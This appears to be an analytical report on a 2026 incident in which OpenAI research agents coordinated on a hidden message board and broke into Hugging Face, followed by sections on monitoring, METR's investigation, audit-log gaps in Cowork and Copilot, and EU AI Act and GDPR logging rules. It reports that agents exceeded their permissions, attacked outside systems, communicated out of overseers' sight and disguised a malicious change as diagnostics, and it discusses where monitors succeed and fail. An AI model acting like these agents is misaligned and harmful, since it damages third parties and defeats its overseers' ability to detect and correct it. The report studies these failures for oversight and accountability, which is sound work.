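In the clearest failure to use records, warnings did not reach the people who could act on them. The internal team knew about the message board in May and the on-call staff in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. The reading in the title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) fits the June decision better than a shortage of logs does. With more detailed logs, staff might have identified the agents sooner, but those who let the run continue had already found the message board.

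OpenAI says part of the problem was that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. A security team that finds a compromised server usually looks for the flaw and repairs it, and might see the agents' cooperation as incidental, while a researcher who studies AI behaviour might consider it the most worrying part of the incident. OpenAI plans to specify which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

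*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives with concerns about how OpenAI was monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but it relies on the unnamed employees for the claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response. If their account is accurate, the executives knew about the gap in monitoring and chose to accept it.

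### Whether OpenAI's present monitoring would have caught the intrusion

OpenAI claims its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing is plausible because the new message board appeared about two and a half days before a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential data, and agents often described what they were doing in plain terms. One agent that declined to take part called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, which checks risky tool calls before the harness carries them out, on a set of transcripts from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

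However, the claim rests on a retrospective test. For its review of past runs, OpenAI adjusted its monitor to catch more of the behaviour it already knew had occurred. It does not explain how far the deployed system reflects these adjustments. A monitor tuned with knowledge of one incident will usually do well on that incident, so that result is weaker evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

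OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. This rate matters especially here because ExploitGym instructs agents to attack software, so a monitor has to distinguish the permitted attack from an unauthorised attack on Artifactory. A more convincing test would run the deployed monitor, without further adjustment, on ordinary evaluations from the same weeks and count both false and correct alarms.

Even a correct alert does not by itself stop an agent. The June alert reached staff two weeks before the intrusion, and they let the run continue. If that alert had counted as severe, OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm might have made more difference than an additional monitor, because staff would have found it hard to dismiss the alert once they had confirmed that agents were misusing Artifactory.

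A page more than a day before the breach might also have come after other harm. If it had arrived 24 hours before the first disclosure of data, at 04:38 UTC on 10 July, and staff had stopped the agents within an hour, they would have acted about four hours before an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face user credentials. But they would have been 21 hours too late to protect the customer on Modal. An earlier page might have protected that customer too, but OpenAI does not say when its monitor would have sent one.

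The outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), did not test the claim. Its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

A good monitoring result for the models in this incident also does not guarantee one for their successors. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation runs with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every other use of Astra-class models with tools. But the agents that led the intrusion reasoned at great length, whereas Astra tends to write less.

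### Critics' replies and later disclosures

OpenAI's first public statement drew criticism for how it described the company's role. The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership". Timnit Gebru, director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied that Hugging Face had simply found an intruder and then learned that it was OpenAI. The later timeline supports her on the order of events, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert. It also shows that OpenAI found the match through its own investigation, with Hugging Face's help.

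In the same article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the surrounding community. He argued that the public would demand transparency and stronger safeguards from such a company rather than admire the chemical.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", but in an article published the same day it used "should have". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim than either. An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since even after the July repairs, agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

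Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that OpenAI's report "makes the case against self-monitoring better than we ever could". The incident partly supports him, because only Hugging Face, the target, detected the attack while it was under way. But outside monitors would have needed access to OpenAI's records to identify the agents, and someone with the authority to stop them.

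OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. This change affects which records matter. An investigator looking for a security flaw can start with server logs, but finding out whether models behave this way elsewhere requires searching the records of unrelated runs.

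OpenAI began such a search and by 25 September had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments, universities and public agencies. The review found models that had bypassed access controls or used exposed login details. In other cases, they had posted information on outside sites, for example by using public wiki pages as message boards.

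The number of notifications does not show how often such behaviour occurs, because OpenAI has not said how many runs it searched. The review also cannot find activity that left no record. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve internal documents about the Hugging Face incident.

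## Reconstructing and auditing what an agent did

OpenAI could search its models' past runs because it had kept the records. Customers and outside investigators usually have fewer records, because another company decides which records exist and which they may see.

### Cowork outside the audit log

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs in an isolated virtual machine on the user's computer and can read and change files there. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date its first preview to 12 January 2026 and its general release to 9 April.

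Organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan normally have three ways to check what employees do with Claude. The audit log lists events such as sign-ins and file uploads, a data export contains the text of chats, and the Compliance API lets an organisation's own software retrieve records. In late March, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) warned that none of the three captured Cowork activity. Cowork kept its conversation history on each employee's computer, and administrators could not manage or export it centrally.

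Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails for compliance: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". But the preview was on by default, so administrators who had not read this warning might not have known that audit coverage was missing. At the time, Cowork could only be turned on or off for the whole organisation. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* explains that the university kept the product off for all of its users and considered the missing audit coverage its most critical concern.

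An employee at the bank might have asked Cowork to tidy a folder of client applications, and Cowork might have overwritten one of them. The only full record of the session would have been on that employee's laptop. If the bank had suspected the employee of causing the damage deliberately, the employee would have held the main evidence.

Cowork's exclusion from the audit log probably mattered least. Anthropic's list of events for this log includes creating, renaming and deleting a conversation, but no tool calls. An export covers the past 180 days and identifies chats by a code, without their content. Even if the log had included Cowork, the bank would have learned little more than that a session had taken place.

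### What OpenTelemetry offered in the meantime

Organisations could still collect telemetry from Cowork through OpenTelemetry. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the events covered tool calls, files the agent read or modified, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action. The bank could have used these events to find out which file Cowork changed and whether the employee had agreed to the change.

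In March, Anthropic wrote that the events Cowork sends did not replace audit logging for compliance purposes. It gave no reason, but the documentation suggests several. Cowork sends the events from the employee's device over that device's own network connection, so the record depends on the machine under investigation. Cowork also reads the settings only when a session starts, so an administrator must have set up a destination before then.

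Another setting on each device controls what the events contain. If nobody has set it, current versions of the desktop application send only metadata, while some older versions also send prompts and responses. This may explain why Kovrr received prompts from one version of Cowork and redacted text from another. An organisation whose employees used different versions could have had the full text of one person's session and almost none of a colleague's.

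An investigator who sorts events by sequence number can also get them in the wrong order, because the numbering restarts when a paused session resumes. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first and using the sequence number only to order events with the same timestamp.

### The Compliance API since August 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the Compliance API began returning transcripts of cloud Cowork sessions on 3 August. Sessions on users' machines followed on 11 August, together with those of Claude Code, and both kinds left beta on 26 August. Transcripts of desktop sessions arrived four months after the general release. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* acknowledges that the change "closes a gap".

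It did not close the gap for past sessions. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says the list omits any session on a user's machine that ended before capture started for the organisation. If Cowork overwrote the bank's file in June, the bank must still look for the history on the employee's laptop. The transcripts also require an Enterprise plan, so organisations on the cheaper Team plan still depend on OpenTelemetry.

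For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic assembles the transcript on its own servers from the requests that reach the Claude API, so employees cannot delete it by wiping their computers. But the transcript includes only what passed between the computer and Anthropic. It therefore misses whatever a program started by the agent does on the machine.

Anthropic recommends the Compliance API for retrieving session content, but OpenTelemetry answers some questions that the transcripts do not.

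| What an investigator wants to know | OpenTelemetry, metadata only | Compliance API, session on a user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee asked for | No | Yes |
| Which tool the agent called | Yes | Yes |
| What the tool returned | Only its size and whether the call succeeded | Text, up to a size limit |
| Whether a person approved the call | Yes | Not listed among the contents |
| Which folders the employee had connected | Yes | No |
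| How Claude reasoned | No | No |

An investigator would ideally have both a user's telemetry and that user's Compliance API records. Anthropic includes a shared account identifier so that customers can match the two.

The transcripts omit the model's reasoning and replace its standing instructions with a marker and images and PDFs with placeholders. If the bank wanted to know why an agent accepted a forged passport, it would find the agent's conclusion but not the scan, the agent's reasoning or the rules it was supposed to follow. By default, the API also cuts off each tool input and each text entry in a tool's result after 10,000 bytes, which a long credit file could exceed. Reviewers can request up to about 100 times that amount.

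Reviewers can't always tell why a record is missing. If a reviewer requests a session from a user's machine and the API returns "not found", the session may never have existed, may belong to an organisation outside the reviewer's access, may be subject to zero data retention, or may have passed its retention period. Within a transcript, "not captured" does not necessarily mean that Anthropic stored nothing, because Anthropic uses the same label for content that its data-handling policies withhold. An auditor could therefore mistake a deliberate restriction for evidence that the agent did nothing.

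A customer can also lose records through a small mistake in its own software. Many organisations will copy new transcripts into their own archive at regular intervals. Anthropic warns that if the period covered by each request starts exactly where the last one ended, a session still being indexed at that moment will be permanently missing from the archive, with no error message. It recommends overlapping the periods and removing duplicates afterwards.

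Deletion rules vary by product. Transcripts from users' machines usually last six years, but only 30 days in organisations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for US health data. For Claude Tag, the version of Claude that employees call from the messaging service Slack, deleting a Slack channel also deletes the transcripts of sessions started there, so a person who wants to remove evidence might not need access to the Compliance API.

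Restrictions can also apply to existing records. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the API's Activity Feed records who did what and when, but not prompts or responses. On 24 September, Anthropic removed file names and document titles from this feed, including from entries recorded before the change. Reviewers with a more powerful access key can still look up a name by its identifier. The change hides file names that reveal private matters, such as a client's illness, but an auditor with only the feed can no longer search it for a particular document.

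### Copilot's missing audit entries

Anthropic's customers could read about the gap in Cowork's records, but Microsoft's customers were not told about a similar gap in 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search and summarise a company's documents. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio described it that August in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Copilot normally created an audit entry when it read a file for a user, but the entry was missing when Korman asked it to summarise a file without linking to it.

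An employee about to leave the bank could have used this to read confidential files without creating the usual record. The record could also be missing by accident, whenever Copilot answered without a link.

Korman had reported the problem to Microsoft in July, and Microsoft fixed it in August. According to Korman, Microsoft declined to assign it a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, because customers received the fix automatically. He also said Microsoft had no plans to notify them.

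That reasoning is sound for most flaws in cloud software, but not for a flaw in an audit log, because the fix improved only later records. A company that had searched its older logs for access to a leaked file and found none might have wrongly cleared someone. It needed to know which dates were affected to reopen the investigation.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators face the same problem on a larger scale. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

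The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had set up in Artifactory. It contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the letters "zz", which the agents used to mark messages. Many of these were fragments of files, and the investigators reassembled them into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other source was a set of transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

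The first set of transcripts was far from complete, and OpenAI supplied more as the investigators pointed out what was missing.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts available | What the investigators concluded about their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain to support confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
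| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

The dates also show why retention periods matter. The relevant runs took place between 7 and 13 July. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Anthropic does with most ordinary API text, the transcripts of these runs would have disappeared between 6 and 12 August. This would have had little effect on the first two visits, but the nearly complete set of transcripts would no longer have existed by the third.

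### Estimating what is missing

Investigators cannot tell from a set of transcripts alone whether the set is complete. METR checked for missing transcripts by comparing the set with the message board, since a complete set would include the action that wrote each message.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the corresponding actions. The share they found estimates how much of the agents' activity on the board appears in the transcripts.

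The investigators first did this during the second visit. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those to their authors. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 45%, by a standard calculation. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. It put the share at roughly 30% after allowing for authors that the search had missed.

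METR had proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because reconstructing the rest would take substantial time. After confirming that about 70% of the activity was missing, OpenAI assembled a larger set and invited the investigators back.

METR found that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured somewhat less, a bit over 90%, because most of them were missing a small part of the run. Some parts were lost when an agent's container (the closed environment in which it worked) was reset, and some transcripts appear to end too early.

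A sample of 100 messages still leaves some uncertainty. If the investigators had traced 92 of them, for instance, the true share could plausibly lie between 85% and 96%. The method also misses activity that left no message. OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the main board, so an agent that took part in the attack without using that board could be absent from both sources. METR found evidence that agents exchanged files elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets, but judged from its scans that this was a small minority of their communication.

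The board might also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on the machines that ran Artifactory. METR found several failed attempts to edit or delete messages and no successful ones, and it considers a material change unlikely. However, it did not have the transcripts from those last days.

A company can apply the same test to its own archive if a second party keeps an independent record. The bank could draw 100 credit checks at random from the bureau's invoice and look for each in the agent's transcripts. If it found 80, about a fifth of the agent's credit checks would be missing from the archive. The test would not detect missing records of work that did not involve the bureau, such as changes to the bank's own files.

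### What the transcripts established

With the nearly complete set, METR could describe a much larger group than a single transcript would have shown. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some became coordinators, including one that sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. The agents that accepted assignments often passed parts of the work on to others.

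The agents' reasoning also helped establish their motive. Many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the secret code that counted as proof of success. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained without using the intended flaw. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

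As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the code. An important reason for the attack was their false belief that the check was on. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's server logs, because the belief appeared only in the agents' reasoning and messages.

The investigators also searched for signs that agents had tried to deceive people. The strongest examples they found were modest. In one, an agent made a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories and described it as temporary network diagnostics. METR warns that its scans could have missed clearer cases if there were only a few. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every alteration METR found was small and easy to spot.

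Other questions remained open even with more than 90% of the activity on record. METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at almost the same moment around the start of 12 July, sharply reducing the activity against Hugging Face.

The order of events was also uncertain. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time. Their estimates are probably good enough to show which day an idea spread through the board, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had it first. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by recording a time stamp for every action, which takes almost no storage.

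### Relying on AI to read the records

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran it as a team of agents, many of which directed further agents. Safety filters obstructed the work, as they had obstructed Hugging Face's own analysis, until OpenAI provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process per minute tenfold. The investigators had only six days, and the transcripts would have been of limited use to them without this help.

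The AI analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often did not highlight the most important findings, so the investigators could check only part of it.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its account of the malicious change to Hugging Face's repository did not clearly state that the agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the incident, it suggested that the first analyst might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

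GPT-5.6 Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Having another company's model do part of the reading would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let its transcripts leave its systems.

METR is therefore less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones that people can check by hand. The completeness figures are more trustworthy than the descriptions of individual agents' behaviour, because OpenAI repeated the early completeness test on a larger sample, while many of the descriptions depend on a single AI summary.

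Human misunderstandings also lasted a long time. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator described above.

### The terms of access

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

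The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's 28 July proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. This was reasonable, given the number of impossible tasks, but it also directed attention to a cause outside OpenAI.

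METR's proposal also covered three topics that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. These questions matter most for judging the risk from later models. The investigators also could not test the main model themselves, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

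OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. In several places they were unsure what the agent had meant, and readers cannot check the paraphrase against the original.

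The damage redaction could do was limited by a condition that the report say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions. METR states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important, but METR saw the full material, whereas with an ordinary redacted report readers have only the company's word.

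OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

METR defends the arrangement in a footnote, saying that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it doesn't want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. The investigators write that this affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

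The course of the investigation partly supports them. OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone, yet it increased the number of transcripts from about 80 to about 1,300 and made nine researchers available for detailed questions. The investigators also had some leverage, because they could publish their doubts about incomplete data. OpenAI invited them back both times they submitted a report that noted this limitation.

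The same footnote is strong evidence for compulsory access. Investigators who need a company's goodwill for their next investigation have a reason to soften the current one, and this team acknowledges feeling that pressure. Readers cannot tell how much it changed the text. A voluntary system covers only companies willing to take part, and a company has less reason to volunteer if it has a lot to hide. Steinhauser's objection to self-monitoring also applies as long as the company under investigation chooses the investigators and their questions.

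Investigators in some other industries do not need the consent of the company they are investigating. After an air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand an airline's records. The airline contributes its technical knowledge, but the board decides what to examine and writes the findings.

A similar body for AI would solve the problem of scope and probably the problem of redaction, since it could set its own rules for protecting trade secrets. It would still need companies to cooperate. METR's team needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had assembled the data, and a company that feared penalties might let its lawyers answer instead. Subpoenas such as the one from Alabama's attorney general can force a company to hand over documents, but prosecutors seek evidence for a legal case and may never publish an account that other developers could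 learn from.

Compulsory access would also achieve little without a duty to keep records. An investigator with full legal powers could not recover the Cowork sessions that no central system captured, or fill in the times that OpenAI's transcripts left out. Some companies might store less if they expected to have to hand over whatever they kept.

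## What the law requires operators to record and to limit

European law, mainly the EU AI Act, requires some companies to keep records of what their AI systems do. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of these duties do not apply yet. Data protection law limits the same records, because an agent's log usually contains personal data. Neither law specifies what an agent's log must contain.

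### Which duties apply, and when

The AI Act applies its logging and oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning highly capable models whose effects could spread widely across the EU.

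The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. If the bank built its onboarding agent around a developer's model, the bank would probably be both the provider and the deployer of the agent. The developer would be the provider of only the model.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons.

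| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in logging (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| Keep logs (Article 19) | Providers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| Keep logs and monitor the system (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
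| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the bank introduced its agent in November 2027, it could run the agent for years without these duties. The amended article does not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. This matters for agents because developers often release new models.

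### What a log has to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and it must help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. The article has no such list for the bank's agent. A full transcript would probably satisfy the article, and a log of tool names, times and result codes might. A single line reading "credit check complete" would hardly help anyone identify a risk.

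*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. The argument is persuasive for approvals, since a deployer cannot properly monitor an agent without knowing what people allowed it to do. But Article 12 does not mention approvals outside biometric identification, so a provider could still argue that a conventional log complies.

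The law may also allow a high-risk system to run without recording events, as long as it is able to record them. If logging is off by default, as telemetry is in Claude Code, the provider might claim that the system still "technically allows" logging. The deployer has to keep only the logs the system has generated, so a deployer that never switched logging on would have none to keep, though it would have difficulty showing that it had monitored the system.

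### Draft standards for logging

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the provider complies with the part of the Act the standard covers.

Two logging standards are in preparation, and neither was final when Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reviewed them in June. National bodies voted on the international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May and carries a warning that it may change without notice.

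The European draft standard has clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, storing and protecting logs, and privacy. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft separates changes inside the system, such as a drop in performance, from changes outside it, such as new users. Providers are to identify the relevant events through risk management. This makes the standard usable in every sector, but two banks with similar agents could decide to log different events. None of the draft's headings mentions agents, tool calls or reasoning.

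The European Commission has not settled its view of agents either. It describes its regulatory considerations on them as "only preliminary" on its help pages.

### What supervisors must be able to see and stop

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the supervisors who use these records can monitor the systems, detect anomalies, interpret their output and override it. Supervisors must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

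The article sets no maximum delay between an agent acting and its supervisor first seeing the action, so it does not expressly rule out the six-hourly summaries discussed earlier. The requirement that oversight match the system's risks and autonomy would still be a good argument against such summaries for an agent that makes payments. The article also does not specify whether supervisors must see the model's reasoning, whether they must be able to stop one agent without stopping them all, or what a safe state is when a payment is half complete.

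Providers must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this duty for focusing on providers, because a system's design and the setting where people use it can also cause the bias. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous permission requests supports this criticism, since a warning in the instructions would probably not have kept testers alert for a whole session.

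The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks fulfil the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so an inspector would have to consult those rules to judge whether a bank monitored its agent adequately.

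### Six months of logs and the limits of the GDPR

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A bank could not rely on a developer's ordinary 30-day copy to meet this minimum.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the bank let the developer hold the only transcripts, the bank could argue that they were outside its control. The developer provides only the model, so these two articles would not require it to keep them. As the agent's provider, the bank would still have to build some logging into the agent, but the developer could lawfully delete the transcripts, which are the most informative record.

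The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that relates to an identifiable person. Two of its principles matter most here:

- **Data minimisation** requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.
- **Storage limitation** allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

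Neither principle specifies which fields to log or how long to keep them, so the bank has to decide both and justify its decisions. Minimisation also requires the data to be "adequate", which means the bank can record too little. For example, a log kept to explain why the bank rejected a client is not adequate if the bank masks so much of it that it cannot explain the rejection.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless EU or national law provides otherwise, and Article 26 specifically mentions data protection law. The AI Act and the GDPR should seldom conflict over how long to keep logs, however, because the GDPR permits processing that a legal obligation requires. The bank could therefore normally refuse a client's request to erase a compulsory log before the required period ended. Deciding what the log should contain is harder, since neither law specifies how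 much personal data the agent should write into it.

Removing too much data can also hide discrimination. The bank cannot easily test whether its agent treats ethnic groups differently if it has no data on ethnicity. The 2026 amendments allow providers and deployers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

### Applying both laws to the bank's agent

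The bank first has to determine whether its agent is high-risk. An agent that judges whether individual clients are creditworthy falls under Annex III. One that only confirms identities and looks for financial fraud probably does not, and then only the GDPR and banking law would determine which records the bank must keep.

If the agent is high-risk, the bank must keep the agent's logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, possibly for much longer than six months. For instance, EU anti-money-laundering law generally requires banks to keep the documents from their identity checks for five years after a client leaves. It is uncertain whether those documents include an agent's transcript. The table gives a cautious reading.

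| Record | Must the bank keep it? | What may it mask? | When must it delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged tool calls, times, results and approvals | Yes, if the agent is high-risk | Names and account numbers, if staff can still match the entry to a client when necessary | When the period in financial services law ends, unless another lawful purpose remains |
| Identity documents | Yes, in the client's file | The extra copy in the agent's transcript | Generally five years after the client leaves |
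| Credit file in the transcript | As far as it forms part of a compulsory log | Details that played no part in the decision | When the bank no longer needs it to explain or defend the decision |
| Model's reasoning | No rule names it, but it may form part of a compulsory log | Personal details that a reviewer does not need | When the bank no longer needs it to explain or defend the decision |

The GDPR still applies to a tokenised log as long as the bank holds the list of codes. To keep records after the deletion date, for example to study how often the agent makes mistakes, the bank would have to anonymise them so that nobody could trace them back to a client.

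The bank must also be able to show that its rules work. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes asking organisations for logs after an incident and hearing three days later that they cannot find them or never stored them. Regulators ask whether an organisation took appropriate measures for the risk. Wityak advises companies that decide against a control to write down why, what they do instead and when they will reconsider. Such a record would help the bank defend leaving credit files out of its logs.

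### Serious incidents involving the most capable models

Article 55 applies to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Its main duties, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, require a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect its model and infrastructure against cyberattacks, and "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay.

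The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a template for it, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Act's article on these reports sets no deadline in days and does not require providers to keep transcripts. A provider that had already deleted the transcripts of the relevant runs could submit a report with very little evidence to support it.

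It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Informal contact can be fast. Commission officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their summer incidents before making them public. However, informal contact leaves the Commission with less to check later than a written report does.

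The 2026 amendments let the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance, and fine it if it disobeys. This power covers AI systems, such as Anthropic's Cowork, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms. It does not cover an agent that a bank builds on another company's model; national authorities supervise such agents.

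### Models that never reach the market

The Next Web points out that Article 55 may not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. Its duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI used this one only for internal research.

The Act's wording considerably strengthens this objection. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models. For AI systems, the Act also covers putting them into service, which includes a company's own use.

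*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to a company's internal AI agents. An internal agent might count as a system that the company has put into service, or its output might be used in the EU. However, the Act exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before release.

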